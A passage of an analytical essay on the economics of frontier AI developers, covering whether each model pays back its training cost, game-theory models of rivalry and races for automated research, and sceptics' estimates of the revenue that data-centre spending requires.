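Amodei included serving costs when he gave Dwarkesh Patel a new set of figures, which he again called stylised. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so its gross margin is 75% and it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. The developer spends $10 billion on the successor in that same year, so it loses $7 billion. *hm* is 3, so the developer could triple the cost of each new model and still break even. These figures are much more favourable than the 2025 figures, since the model now brings in four times its training cost instead of twice.

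They also imply that a model can pay for itself sooner. If sales come in evenly over the year, the model that brings in $4 billion earns back its training cost in four months, while one that brings in twice its cost at a 50% gross margin takes the full twelve months. When Collison suggested that models paid for themselves in nine to twelve months, Amodei would not confirm a figure and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model.

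### How much compute can go to development

The same reasoning applies to how a developer divides its compute. Suppose it rents $100 million of compute a year and uses half of it to serve customers at a gross margin of 50%. Serving customers costs $50 million and brings in $100 million, which covers the whole compute bill, including the $50 million spent on development. The developer can keep releasing new models indefinitely on these terms. More generally, a developer breaks even on compute when the share it spends on development equals its gross margin.

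Now suppose that the developer's compute needs triple every year. Next year it will spend $150 million on inference to serve customers, up from $50 million this year. If it wants to spend as much on developing a model as it will later spend on serving it, it needs $150 million of compute for development this year. It would have to rent $200 million of compute in total on revenue of $100 million, and would lose $100 million.

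A higher gross margin can make up for this. If serving a model costs as much as developing it did, the developer breaks even when its gross margin is *g*/(1 + *g*):

| Cost of each model compared with the last | Gross margin needed to break even |
|---|---:|
| The same | 50% |
| Twice as much | 67% |
| Three times as much | 75% |
| Ten times as much | 91% |

Tunguz estimates that serving customers should leave a margin of 70–80%, which would therefore allow costs to rise by a factor of 2.3 to 4 with each model. The table leaves out staff costs, so the real limits are lower.

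In Amodei's own version of this argument, which describes the industry in a year or two, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half for inference, which brings in $150 billion of revenue, and half for training, leaving a profit of $50 billion. He told Dwarkesh Patel that profit depends mainly on how well a developer forecasts demand, because it has to order compute a year or two ahead. At his ratio of $3 of revenue for each dollar of inference, demand for $60 billion of inference would bring in $180 billion and leave a profit of $80 billion, though research would get less compute than planned. If demand were only $30 billion, revenue would be $90 billion and the developer would lose $10 billion, with $70 billion of compute left for research.

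Patel objected that a developer need not stop at putting half of its compute into research. If better models are worth so much, it should put in more and forgo the profit. Amodei replied that returns diminish. Spending $70 billion on training instead of $50 billion gives a model only 1.4 times as large, and since performance improves with the logarithm of compute, the extra $20 billion may be better spent on inference or better engineers.

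This reply is hard to reconcile with the 2025 example, in which ten times the spending brought ten times the revenue. If that still held, the last $20 billion would earn as good a return as the first $50 billion. Amodei could answer that the developer would then lack the compute to serve the better model. But if the returns themselves diminish, *m* falls as models get larger, and profits on past models are a poor guide to profits on the next one.

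### What would confirm or refute the view

If growth causes the losses, they should shrink relative to revenue once development costs rise more slowly. A developer that cut its development spending should also become profitable quickly, so its losses would be a choice. Altman has gone further, telling reporters that OpenAI could probably run profitably and still stay ahead of its rivals if it needed to, Axios reports. There is some doubt about whether OpenAI was profitable even without training costs. According to a second-hand account by 827a, an internet forum user, the hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* recalled that Altman had asked Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, to confirm that it was, and that Lightcap had answered only that it was close.

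Amodei does not think a developer could stop training altogether, because it would fall behind and lose its customers. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the profits would last two months. Amodei expects costs to level off, so that *g* falls to about 1 rather than to zero. A single developer can safely let its costs level off only if its rivals do the same, or if their extra spending no longer buys them much better models.

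Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, points out that the view also assumes that the return does not fall as models become more expensive, and that a model stays ahead long enough to earn it. Dubach imagines an open-weight model catching up with a $10 billion model after six months. If that ended the expensive model's sales, a model with Amodei's 2025 return and a 50% gross margin would recover only half its cost, while one with his 2026 figures would still earn one and a half times its cost. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, in *Can AI companies become profitable*, have tried to work out whether a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5, paid for itself.

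Competition on price could lower the return even if the model stays ahead. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* objects that every developer plans to use inference revenue to pay for training, and that Google's best strategy is to keep inference cheap. Amodei responds to this kind of worry by arguing that the industry will have three or four large companies, as cloud computing does, with models that differ more than cloud services do. He argues that competition in such a market reduces margins but does not eliminate them.

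The clearest evidence against the view would be a series of models that each earned less per dollar of development than the one before. Losses that continued after development spending levelled off would also be hard to reconcile with it. So far the evidence is mixed. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Amodei had said in February that this could happen in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. The profit shows that revenue can exceed costs even while costs are rising, at least for one quarter, but it doesn't show what happens when scaling slows. At OpenAI, quarterly sales growth slowed to 18% while losses grew, according to *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (Semafor, 2026). That would count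 against the view if newer models were earning a lower return, but less so if OpenAI had increased its spending on the next model.

Altman proposed his own test in the December interview, saying that people would be right to worry if OpenAI had a lot of compute that it could not sell at a profit. But a developer can nearly always use spare compute for research, as Amodei expects it to do when demand disappoints, so poor demand might never leave any chips idle. A falling share of compute used for customers would be a clearer sign of poor demand.

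### If models stop improving

Amodei told Cheeky Pint that the cycle could end in two ways. Training costs may rise until models cannot get any larger, which would leave a large and very profitable business. Or models may stop improving before then, in which case the developer will have paid for a model that earns it nothing extra. Amodei treats this as a one-time loss, after which "the business returns to whatever scale it was at".

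In his example, the loss would be the $10 billion spent in 2025. If the older model kept bringing in $2 billion a year at a gross margin of 50%, the developer would need ten years to earn that back. It might not have that long, because rivals and open-weight developers could catch up with a model that was no longer improving and force its price down.

For the business to return to its earlier scale, its compute bills would also have to fall to their earlier level. Amodei was much more worried about that in February 2026. He told Dwarkesh Patel that a developer that committed to $1 trillion of compute a year and took in $800 billion would go bankrupt, and that no hedge could prevent it.

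## The view that rivals force developers to keep spending

On the rivalry view, a developer pays for its next model because customers will not keep paying for the old one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, quotes Amodei's warning that Anthropic would "lose and stop existing as a company" if it stayed out of the competition. Amodei also defends the growth view. The two views differ over what the next round of development spending buys, but both can be true of one company, because a model can earn back its cost and still need replacing.

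The invented developer from the income statement illustrates the difference between upkeep and expansion. In year 2 it had revenue of $300 million and spent $240 million on Model C. Suppose Model C brings in $500 million in year 3, and that without it Model B's sales would have fallen to $100 million. Model C then adds $400 million, but half of that replaces sales the developer would otherwise have lost. By this measure, about $120 million of the development spending was upkeep and $120 million was expansion. If Model B could have kept earning $300 million without a replacement, all of the spending would have been expansion, and the developer could have stopped spending without losing revenue. Real accounts give only total development spending, since nobody observes what a model would have sold if its developer had not replaced it.

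Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to rapidly depreciating infrastructure, because a developer has to earn its money back before a competitor or a successor makes the model obsolete. Unlike a bridge or a power station, a model doesn't wear out with use. It loses value only because customers can get something better, so its owner can't slow the depreciation with maintenance. The speed depends on what rivals release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had arguably overtaken the base version of OpenAI's GPT-5 within three months.

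The comparison fits the research behind a model less well. Sevilla and colleagues point out that the work on GPT-5 probably helps OpenAI build later models. What the researchers learn can outlast the product if they stay and rivals do not work out the same methods.

### A game with two developers

Suppose that developers A and B have equally good models, and that each earns $10 billion a year after the cost of serving customers. Each can hold, which means it keeps selling its present model, or spend $6 billion on a successor. If both spend, the better models attract some new customers, and each earns $12 billion before paying for development. If only one spends, it earns $18 billion and the other is left with $4 billion. After development costs, the invented profits in billions of dollars are:

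| | B holds | B spends |
|---|---:|---:|
| A holds | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A spends | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B holds, A can raise its profit from $10 billion to $12 billion by spending. If B spends, A can raise its profit from $4 billion to $6 billion by spending too. A therefore earns more by spending, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both spend and earn $6 billion each, when they could have earned $10 billion each by holding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, though only the developers are worse off, since their customers get better models.

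The result does not depend on either developer losing money. But if each also had $7 billion of staff and other costs, each would lose $1 billion a year when both spent, and a developer that held back while its rival spent would lose $3 billion. Spending would still be the better choice for any developer that meant to stay in business.

The result depends on the cost of the successor. Building one adds $8 billion to A's earnings whatever B does, because A earns $18 billion instead of $10 billion if B doesn't build one, and $12 billion instead of $4 billion if B does. But when both build one, each earns only $2 billion more than if neither had.

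| Cost of a successor | What each developer does | Effect on both |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $2 billion | Spends | Better off than if neither had spent |
| $2–8 billion | Spends | Worse off than if neither had spent |
| More than $8 billion | Holds | No change |

The first row is close to the growth view, in which the whole industry gains from better models. Both developers could also gain without cheaper successors if better models enlarged the market enough. If each earned $18 billion when both spend, each would keep $12 billion after development costs, more than the $10 billion they get by holding.

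Loyal customers would also remove the dilemma. Suppose a developer that spends alone earns only $14 billion, and its rival keeps $8 billion because most of its customers stay. A successor then adds $4 billion to earnings whatever the other developer does, which is less than it costs, so neither developer builds one. The rivalry view therefore depends heavily on how quickly customers switch and how far prices fall when they can.

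With intermediate loyalty, the best choice depends on the rival. If a lone spender earns $15 billion and the other developer keeps $5 billion, a successor is worth $5 billion to a developer whose rival holds and $7 billion to one whose rival spends. At a cost of $6 billion, each developer holds if it expects the other to hold and spends if it expects the other to spend. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic publicly favours a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier stop under the same conditions, which would fit this case. But a developer in the original dilemma would also welcome a pause by everyone. It would then gain by secretly breaking the agreement, whereas a developer in this case would not.

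Developers also make this choice again with every model, which gives them a reason for restraint that they would not have in a single round. If each holds until the other spends, and both spend in every round after that, the developer that spends first gains $2 billion once and loses $4 billion in every later round. It does better to keep holding as long as it values a dollar in the next round at least a third as much as a dollar today. That condition is easy to meet, but the arrangement only works if each developer can see what the other is doing, and a developer can train a model in private for months. It also fails if spending first could put a developer permanently ahead.

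*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) presents a model of an even purer form of rivalry, in which any number of developers divide costly investment among skills such as coding and mathematics, and each tries to win as many comparisons with the others as it can. One developer's win is another's loss, so if all of them improve equally, they have spent more for the same win rates. The model describes this race well, but it cannot be used to judge whether the spending is worthwhile, because it leaves out the possibility that customers will pay more for better models even when every developer has one.

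### Why a larger market may bring more spending instead of more profit

The two developers could only choose between holding and spending a fixed sum. Real developers choose how much to spend, and other firms can decide to enter the market. The economist John Sutton studied both decisions in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Some sunk costs, such as the price of a basic factory, are the same for every firm. Sutton called others, mainly advertising and research, endogenous because firms choose how much to spend on them to make their products more attractive.

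In a simple version of the model, *n* equal firms share total sales of *S*. Competition gets tougher as firms enter, so each firm has a gross margin of 1/*n* and earns *S*/*n*² before its sunk cost. Firms enter until those earnings just cover that cost. If the sunk cost is fixed at $1 billion per firm, a $16 billion market supports four firms and a $64 billion market supports eight.

Now let firms also compete on quality, and suppose that the sunk cost rises by about β% for each 1% improvement. A firm keeps improving its product until the extra customers no longer pay for the extra cost. Combining this with free entry gives

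*n* + 1/*n* − 2 = β/2.

The size of the market does not appear in the equation. When β is 4.5, there is room for four firms, however much customers spend.

| Total sales | Firms, fixed sunk cost | Sunk cost of each | Firms, competing on quality | Sunk cost of each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $16 billion | 4 | $1 billion | 4 | $1 billion |
| $64 billion | 8 | $1 billion | 4 | $4 billion |

In the larger market, the four firms that compete on quality each spend four times as much and sell a product about 36% better. None makes a profit after sunk costs, though sales have quadrupled. Sutton tested the idea on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Industries that advertised heavily stayed concentrated even in large countries, while those that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, could have many small producers in larger markets.

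Frontier AI resembles the heavily advertised industries. Revenue has multiplied, but only a handful of companies remain at the frontier, and their spending on compute has grown with their sales. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also put more than $3 billion into marketing, Sutton's original example, in the first half of 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*).

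The theory explains losses less well. In Sutton's theory, firms spend until they break even, and they would not enter if they expected to lose money. Such rivalry can explain why a developer's profits disappear as its market grows, but a developer that loses money year after year must also expect a larger market later or have misjudged the present one.

Sutton's result also requires that improving quality mainly raises fixed costs. Training fits this condition, but models that reason at length also cost more per answer. If the best answers are expensive to produce, many customers will accept cheaper ones, which leaves room for developers behind the frontier, including those with open-weight models.

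This view also depends on customers broadly agreeing on which product is better. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* found that developers continue to differ in what their models are relatively good at, and that usage is spreading across more of them. Sevilla and colleagues likewise see developers forming niches, such as Anthropic's focus on code, which could let each earn revenue for longer. A developer with a niche does not have to match every improvement its rivals make in other areas.

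Rivalry may not last in a small market. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, includes a model in which two developers choose their capabilities first and then their prices. If the potential revenue is too low to sustain competition, only one developer remains. A disappointing market could therefore end the race by removing competitors, leaving the survivor with less reason to keep increasing its spending.

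### Whether leaders or challengers spend more

If rivalry drives the spending, it matters whether the leading company or those behind it face more pressure. Kenneth Arrow gave one answer in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), arguing that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive industry does, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect.

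Suppose the leading developer earns $6 billion a year from its current model and would earn $10 billion if it alone had a successor. If a challenger built the successor first, the challenger would earn $5 billion and the leader's earnings would fall to $2 billion. A leader that saw no threat from the challenger would gain only $4 billion by building the successor, compared with the challenger's $5 billion. On Arrow's reasoning, the challenger should be willing to spend more.

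Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). They pointed out that a leader facing a serious challenger cannot count on keeping its present profit. In the example, the leader earns $10 billion if it gets the successor first and $2 billion if the challenger does, so getting it first is worth $8 billion to the leader but only $5 billion to the challenger. The leader has more at stake because a single seller can usually earn more than two competing sellers earn together, here $10 billion against $7 billion.

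Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can reverse the answer again. If nobody knows when a research project will succeed, the leader keeps earning its old profit until one does. Faster research ends that income sooner, so the leader spends less on research than the challenger when the new product would completely replace the old one.

Gilbert and Newbery's account fits frontier AI better than Arrow's does. A developer has little reason to delay a new model to protect its current one if a rival is about to overtake the current one anyway. The replacement effect may be strongest for Google, because a good chatbot can take visits away from its search engine and the advertisements there. But if people would otherwise leave Google Search for ChatGPT, holding back would not protect Google's search profit.

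Their theory, however, relies on a patent to keep the challenger out, and no patent prevents a second developer from training an equally capable model by a slightly different method. The leader in the example would pay up to $8 billion a year for exclusive use of the successor, but it can buy only a few months' head start. The distinction between leader and challenger is also less clear when one developer is ahead in coding and another in consumer use. If leaders could reliably protect their position by outspending everyone else, the frontier should have become less crowded over time, but *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* found it becoming more crowded.

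### Earnings that the next model destroys

A short head start is worth much less than a long one, and this creates a problem for the rivalry view. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt worked out the relationship in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). In their theory, an innovator earns a monopoly profit until the next innovator makes its product obsolete. If the profit is π a year, the interest rate is *r* and successors arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the innovation is worth

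*V* = π / (*r* + λ).

The threat of replacement works like an addition to the interest rate. For a product that earns $10 billion a year, with interest at 10%, the values are:

| Average time until replacement | λ | Value of the innovation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never replaced | 0 | $100 billion |
| Five years | 0.2 | $33 billion |
| One year | 1 | $9.1 billion |
| Six months | 2 | $4.8 billion |
| Four months | 3 | $3.2 billion |

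A developer that expects its rivals to do a lot of research should therefore spend less on its own, because its model will earn revenue for less time. Rivalry forces a developer to spend more only if its profit from holding falls when rivals spend. In the two-developer game, A's profit from holding falls from $10 billion to $4 billion if B spends. A's profit from spending falls by the same amount, from $12 billion to $6 billion, so spending is still better by $2 billion.

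Aghion and Howitt's innovators are newcomers with no earlier product to lose, whereas a frontier developer already has customers, staff and contracts for compute. When customers leave, it may lose not only revenue but also the experience gained from putting a model to use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines how that experience affects later competition. A developer that drops out of one round could enter the next at a disadvantage.

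The theory also explains how an industry can do too much research. An innovator counts all of its profit as a gain, including the part it took from its predecessor. Aghion and Howitt call this business stealing. They weigh it against a benefit the innovator ignores, which is that others can later build on its discovery. Either effect can be larger. In AI, a model that mostly moves customers from one developer to another adds little for the industry as a whole, but the methods behind it may save later developers a lot of compute.

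The theory assumes that any newcomer can start from the latest discovery and that the old product loses its profit at once. Both assumptions make replacement look more abrupt than it is for AI models. A new frontier developer would need enormous amounts of compute before it had anything to sell, and Anthropic fared better in the third quarter of 2026 than the theory would suggest. Its growth slowed, but its revenue still rose by nearly half in three months. Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown came partly from its models becoming weaker relative to those of its rivals: users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Restrictions linked to data retention and a seasonal dip may also have slowed growth, and a market growing this fast can hide a loss of customers. Anthropic also kept releasing models throughout the quarter, so its results show what can happen to a developer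 that falls behind, and one that stopped releasing models might do much worse.

Garfinkle argues that AI risks becoming a commodity over time. If customers came to see the leading models as interchangeable, they would choose by price. Each developer would then earn less even with an up-to-date model, and a slightly better successor would attract fewer customers. That would weaken the pressure to spend, unless the successor was good enough to stand out again.

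### Automated AI research as a prize

In another version of the rivalry view, developers are competing for a lead that might be permanent. AI systems already help with AI research, and a developer may eventually have systems that design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step. Fortune reports that Anthropic researchers call this recursive self-improvement and say it has not yet happened. If the first developer to achieve it then improved its systems faster than everyone else, coming second could be worth very little.

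Anthropic's prospectus partly supports this version. Mowshowitz thinks the company's core plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not. The wording quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) is more restrained. Anthropic told investors that its models do more and more of its programming and "increasingly perform our research", as part of a warning that misaligned models could undermine that work. Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so a warning about losing to rivals is not a forecast. The prospectus does show that Anthropic already regards automated research as part of its business.

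The size of the prize depends mostly on how long the lead lasts. Take a lead worth $40 billion a year, with interest at 10%. By Aghion and Howitt's formula, it is worth $400 billion if nobody ever catches up, but only $19 billion if a rival is likely to do so in about six months. The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of such contests, in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal competitors then each spend a quarter of the prize:

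| What both developers believe | Value of the prize | Spending by each |
|---|---:|---:|
| The lead will last about six months | $19 billion | $4.8 billion |
| There is a 10% chance that it will be permanent | $57 billion | $14 billion |
| The lead will be permanent | $400 billion | $100 billion |

A one-in-ten chance of a permanent lead is enough to triple the spending. More competitors would raise the total further. Five equal developers would together spend 80% of the value of the prize, compared with 50% for two. Developers could keep spending this way even if the current model never earned back its cost, as long as investors believed in the prize.

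That makes this version hard to test with a developer's accounts, because a large enough prize could justify any loss, so the developer's behaviour is better evidence. Anthropic uses most of its compute for research, as a company in such a race would, but so would a developer preparing a larger product. Amodei's caution about ordering compute is some evidence against this version. If he were confident that a permanent lead was close, it would be strange to turn customers away to avoid the risk of bankruptcy, unless he thought Anthropic could win with the compute it had. But a bankrupt developer cannot win, so some caution makes sense even in a race for a permanent lead.

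There is good reason to doubt that the lead would last, because faster progress does not by itself make it permanent. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If automated research makes capability double every month, they are 64 times as capable, yet the follower still reaches the same point six months later. To stay ahead for good, the leader would have to use those six months to take something the follower needs, such as its customers or its supply of chips.

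The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that AI progress would come from many separate improvements, which competing teams would copy or buy from one another, so no single project was likely to outrun the rest of the world. Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and rivals can learn a good deal from a released model.

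Compute may be another limit. An automated researcher can propose experiments almost continuously but still needs chips to run them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, research labour could readily replace compute. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, more labour helped little without more compute. If the second version is right, whoever had the most chips would still have an advantage after research was automated, and developers would have even more reason to buy them.

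Sevilla and colleagues think one laboratory could pull ahead through a secret method, more compute, or models that keep learning about each customer and so become harder to leave. Several developers are close together at the frontier, which suggests that none has yet done this with a product on sale. But the rankings cover only models that outsiders can use, so a developer that kept its best system for its own research could be further ahead than they show.

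## The view that developers have committed more than customers will pay for

Sceptics argue that developers can spend more than customers pay them because investors cover the difference. They expect the spending to stop when investors stop funding it, which would end the race between rivals even if every developer still wanted to build the next model.

The best-known sceptic is Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*. In *Running Dry*, Zitron (2026) argues that "all of this ends when the money runs out", meaning when lenders tire of data centres and venture capitalists tire of AI start-ups. He wrote this on 3 November, just after OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation and raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion.

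Some economists and fund managers make narrower claims. *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who sees "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the technology sector. Slok finds that revenue per worker and profit margins are rising at the seven largest American technology companies but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. If customers gain nothing from AI, they will eventually stop paying for it. But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales are well under 1% of those of S&P 500 companies, so even a good return on what customers spend with them would hardly show in the averages yet.

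The economist Paul Kedrosky thinks Anthropic's prospectus shows the business at its best, just before it becomes much more capital-intensive. The investor Jim Chanos suggested in February 2026 that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses", according to The Information. OpenAI expects revenue of $284 billion in 2030, including $102 billion from advertising, which it began testing only this year.

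### How much revenue the chips need

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia has published the best-known calculation behind this view four times. He doubles Nvidia's yearly sales of data centre chips, because he reckons that chips are half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles the result to leave a 50% gross margin for the companies that rent out the chips and sell AI products. The revenue required was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised it to $1.5 trillion in July 2026.

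That $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's purchases have to bring in over their whole life. The yearly figure is much smaller. Suppose the industry spends $1 trillion on AI data centres in a year, which is roughly what Epoch AI expects for 2026, and that everything it buys lasts five years. Depreciation is then $200 billion a year. At a gross margin of 50%, customers have to pay twice that:

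$1,000 billion / (5 × 0.5) = $400 billion a year, for five years.

But if the industry keeps spending $1 trillion a year, by the fifth year it will be using five years' worth of purchases and will need $2 trillion a year from customers.

Other estimates fall in the same range. Using Epoch AI's cost model for a one-gigawatt site would raise the $400 billion figure to about $450 billion. In *Don't Look Up*, Zitron calculates that $1 trillion of Nvidia's chips would need $360–435 billion a year in rental income. By Cahn's reckoning, the data centres housing those chips would cost $2 trillion and depreciate by $400 billion a year. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble*, from the investment newsletter anomalyinvestments, cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that the industry needs $650 billion of new revenue a year for a 10% return, and the consultancy Bain's estimate of $2 trillion a year by 2030.

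Actual spending is still rising. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. On the same assumptions, their purchases from those three years alone would require nearly $1.2 trillion of revenue a year. Some of that money is spent on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

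OpenAI and Anthropic earn far less than any of these figures. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. OpenAI's most recent figure is $6.7 billion for the second quarter, or about $27 billion a year. Their combined $95 billion is less than a quarter of the $400 billion that one year's purchases need, and about a twentieth of $2 trillion.

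A gross margin of 50% is also smaller than it sounds, because the data centre's owner and the developer share it. Suppose a megawatt costs its owner $8.5 million a year and customers pay $17 million for what it produces. If the owner rents it to a developer for $12.5 million, the developer keeps only $4.5 million, or 26% of its revenue, to pay for staff, marketing and everything else.

### Who uses the compute

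OpenAI and Anthropic use only a small part of those data centres, so they do not have to pay for all of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The share was probably still under half with xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta included. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and YouTube. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold in 2025 were already running.

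But OpenAI and Anthropic's share is growing. In Epoch AI's illustration, their compute grows fourfold each year while the world's grows threefold. At those rates, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The table applies these shares to the calculation above, in billions of dollars a year.

| Share used by OpenAI and Anthropic | Revenue needed for one year's purchases | Revenue needed for five years' purchases |
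|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 80 | 400 |
| 40% | 160 | 800 |
| 80% | 320 | 1,600 |

Their present revenue of $95 billion covers only the smallest of these amounts. If the industry keeps spending $1 trillion a year, the two companies need about four times their present revenue even if their share stays at 20%, and about eight times if it doubles. That is a lot of growth, but Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

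The correction helps the developers more than it helps the cloud companies that sell to them. Zitron's *The AI Demand Bubble* collects analysts' estimates of how much of the hyperscalers' AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Barclays puts their share at 73% for Amazon in 2026, though UBS's figure for Amazon is 59%. Wells Fargo puts it at 70% or more for Microsoft. Barclays expects Amazon to take in $8.5 billion this year from AI customers other than the two developers, while Amazon plans capital expenditure of $220 billion.

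A share of 70% is compatible with Epoch AI's 15–20%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and they don't charge themselves for using it in search or advertising. The companies' ordinary sales have to pay for those chips. Meta's revenue rose 30% in the first half of 2026 and Alphabet's rose 23%, according to figures compiled by the programmer Dan Luu. AI may have helped, but neither company's accounts show how much of the increase came from the chips.

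### Railways, fibre and chips

Defenders of the spending often say that societies have overbuilt before and been glad of it later. Their usual example is the British railway boom of the 1840s. Parliament approved 272 railway acts in 1846, and companies never built about a third of the lines it authorised. Investors could buy shares for a small deposit and owed the rest when the company called for it. By 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their value, and many investors had to sell other assets to meet the calls. In the United States, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track were insolvent by 1894. Most of the lines stayed in use for decades under new owners or with cheaper financing.

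Telecoms companies repeated the pattern with optical fibre in the late 1990s. They planned for internet traffic to double every hundred days, but it was doubling about once a year. Several companies laid cables along the same routes, and better lasers let each strand carry far more data, so most of the fibre went unused. Global Crossing, which had assets of more than $20 billion on its books, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July. Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers that had lent their customers money all lost heavily. The buyers got cheap cables, which later carried streaming video and cloud computing traffic.

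Cahn accepts part of the comparison with railways. In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* (2024), he expected cheaper computing to help start-ups and the harm to fall mainly on investors. But he pointed out that the owner of the only track between two cities can charge a good price, whereas chips in one data centre do much the same work as chips in another. When supply is plentiful, data-centre owners cut prices almost to running costs, as airlines often do.

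Chips also lose value in a way that track and fibre do not. Nvidia's B100 was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more money, which would halve the price of a calculation. Engineers can upgrade old fibre by replacing the equipment at each end, but an old chip stays as slow as it was and uses electricity whenever it runs. How quickly chips lose value in practice is disputed.

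This matters most if demand arrives late. Suppose the industry builds $1 trillion of data centres and customers arrive five years later than planned. After the same delay, most of a fibre network would still have decades of use left. In Epoch AI's cost model, about $630 billion of the trillion would have gone on servers and networking, which would have reached the end of their assumed five-year life. The other $370 billion, for buildings, land, cooling and power equipment, would still be useful. Zitron doubts that even these remaining assets would lead to a recovery like the one after the dot-com crash, because unfinished sites would cost as much to complete as before and investors would no longer be funding them.

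Bandwidth prices collapsed after the fibre boom because the cables were empty, but the price of renting AI chips has so far risen. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price had gone up about 30% during the year.

### How the sceptics' forecasts fared

Zitron has made specific forecasts about OpenAI since *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (2024), including several in an April 2025 issue of Where's Your Ed At. Cahn made his forecasts in *AI's $200B Question* (2023) and *AI in 2026* (December 2025).

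| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cahn: the industry is building too much chip capacity | Chips were scarce again in 2026 |
| July 2024 | Zitron: OpenAI needs at least $5 billion of new capital a year | It has raised far more |
| April 2025 | Zitron: OpenAI has no clear way to reach $12.7 billion of revenue in 2025 | $13.07 billion |
| April 2025 | Zitron: OpenAI will spend at least $28 billion in 2025 | $34 billion |
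| April 2025 | Zitron: OpenAI will burn at least $14 billion in 2025 | Cash burn of $8–9 billion, operating loss of $20.9 billion |
| April 2025 | Zitron: OpenAI needs more than $40 billion a year, which investors cannot keep supplying | OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| December 2025 | Cahn: data centres will be late in 2026, but more people will use AI | Late deliveries led Microsoft to cut its spending plan by $5 billion; Anthropic's sales soared |

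Zitron correctly predicted that OpenAI's costs would rise steeply and that it would need enormous sums from investors, but he was wrong about how much customers and investors would pay. He also expected the bubble to burst "No later than Q2 2026", according to Luu's review, quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent a record $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

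Anthropic's results weakened the sceptics' case the most. The company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Zitron had told *Vanity Fair* that without the "insane financialization", the whole language-model industry was probably worth $30 billion a year, as the blogger Nick Heer notes in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* Kahn reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, about 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage. This contradicts Zitron's claim, in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, that it is a myth that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

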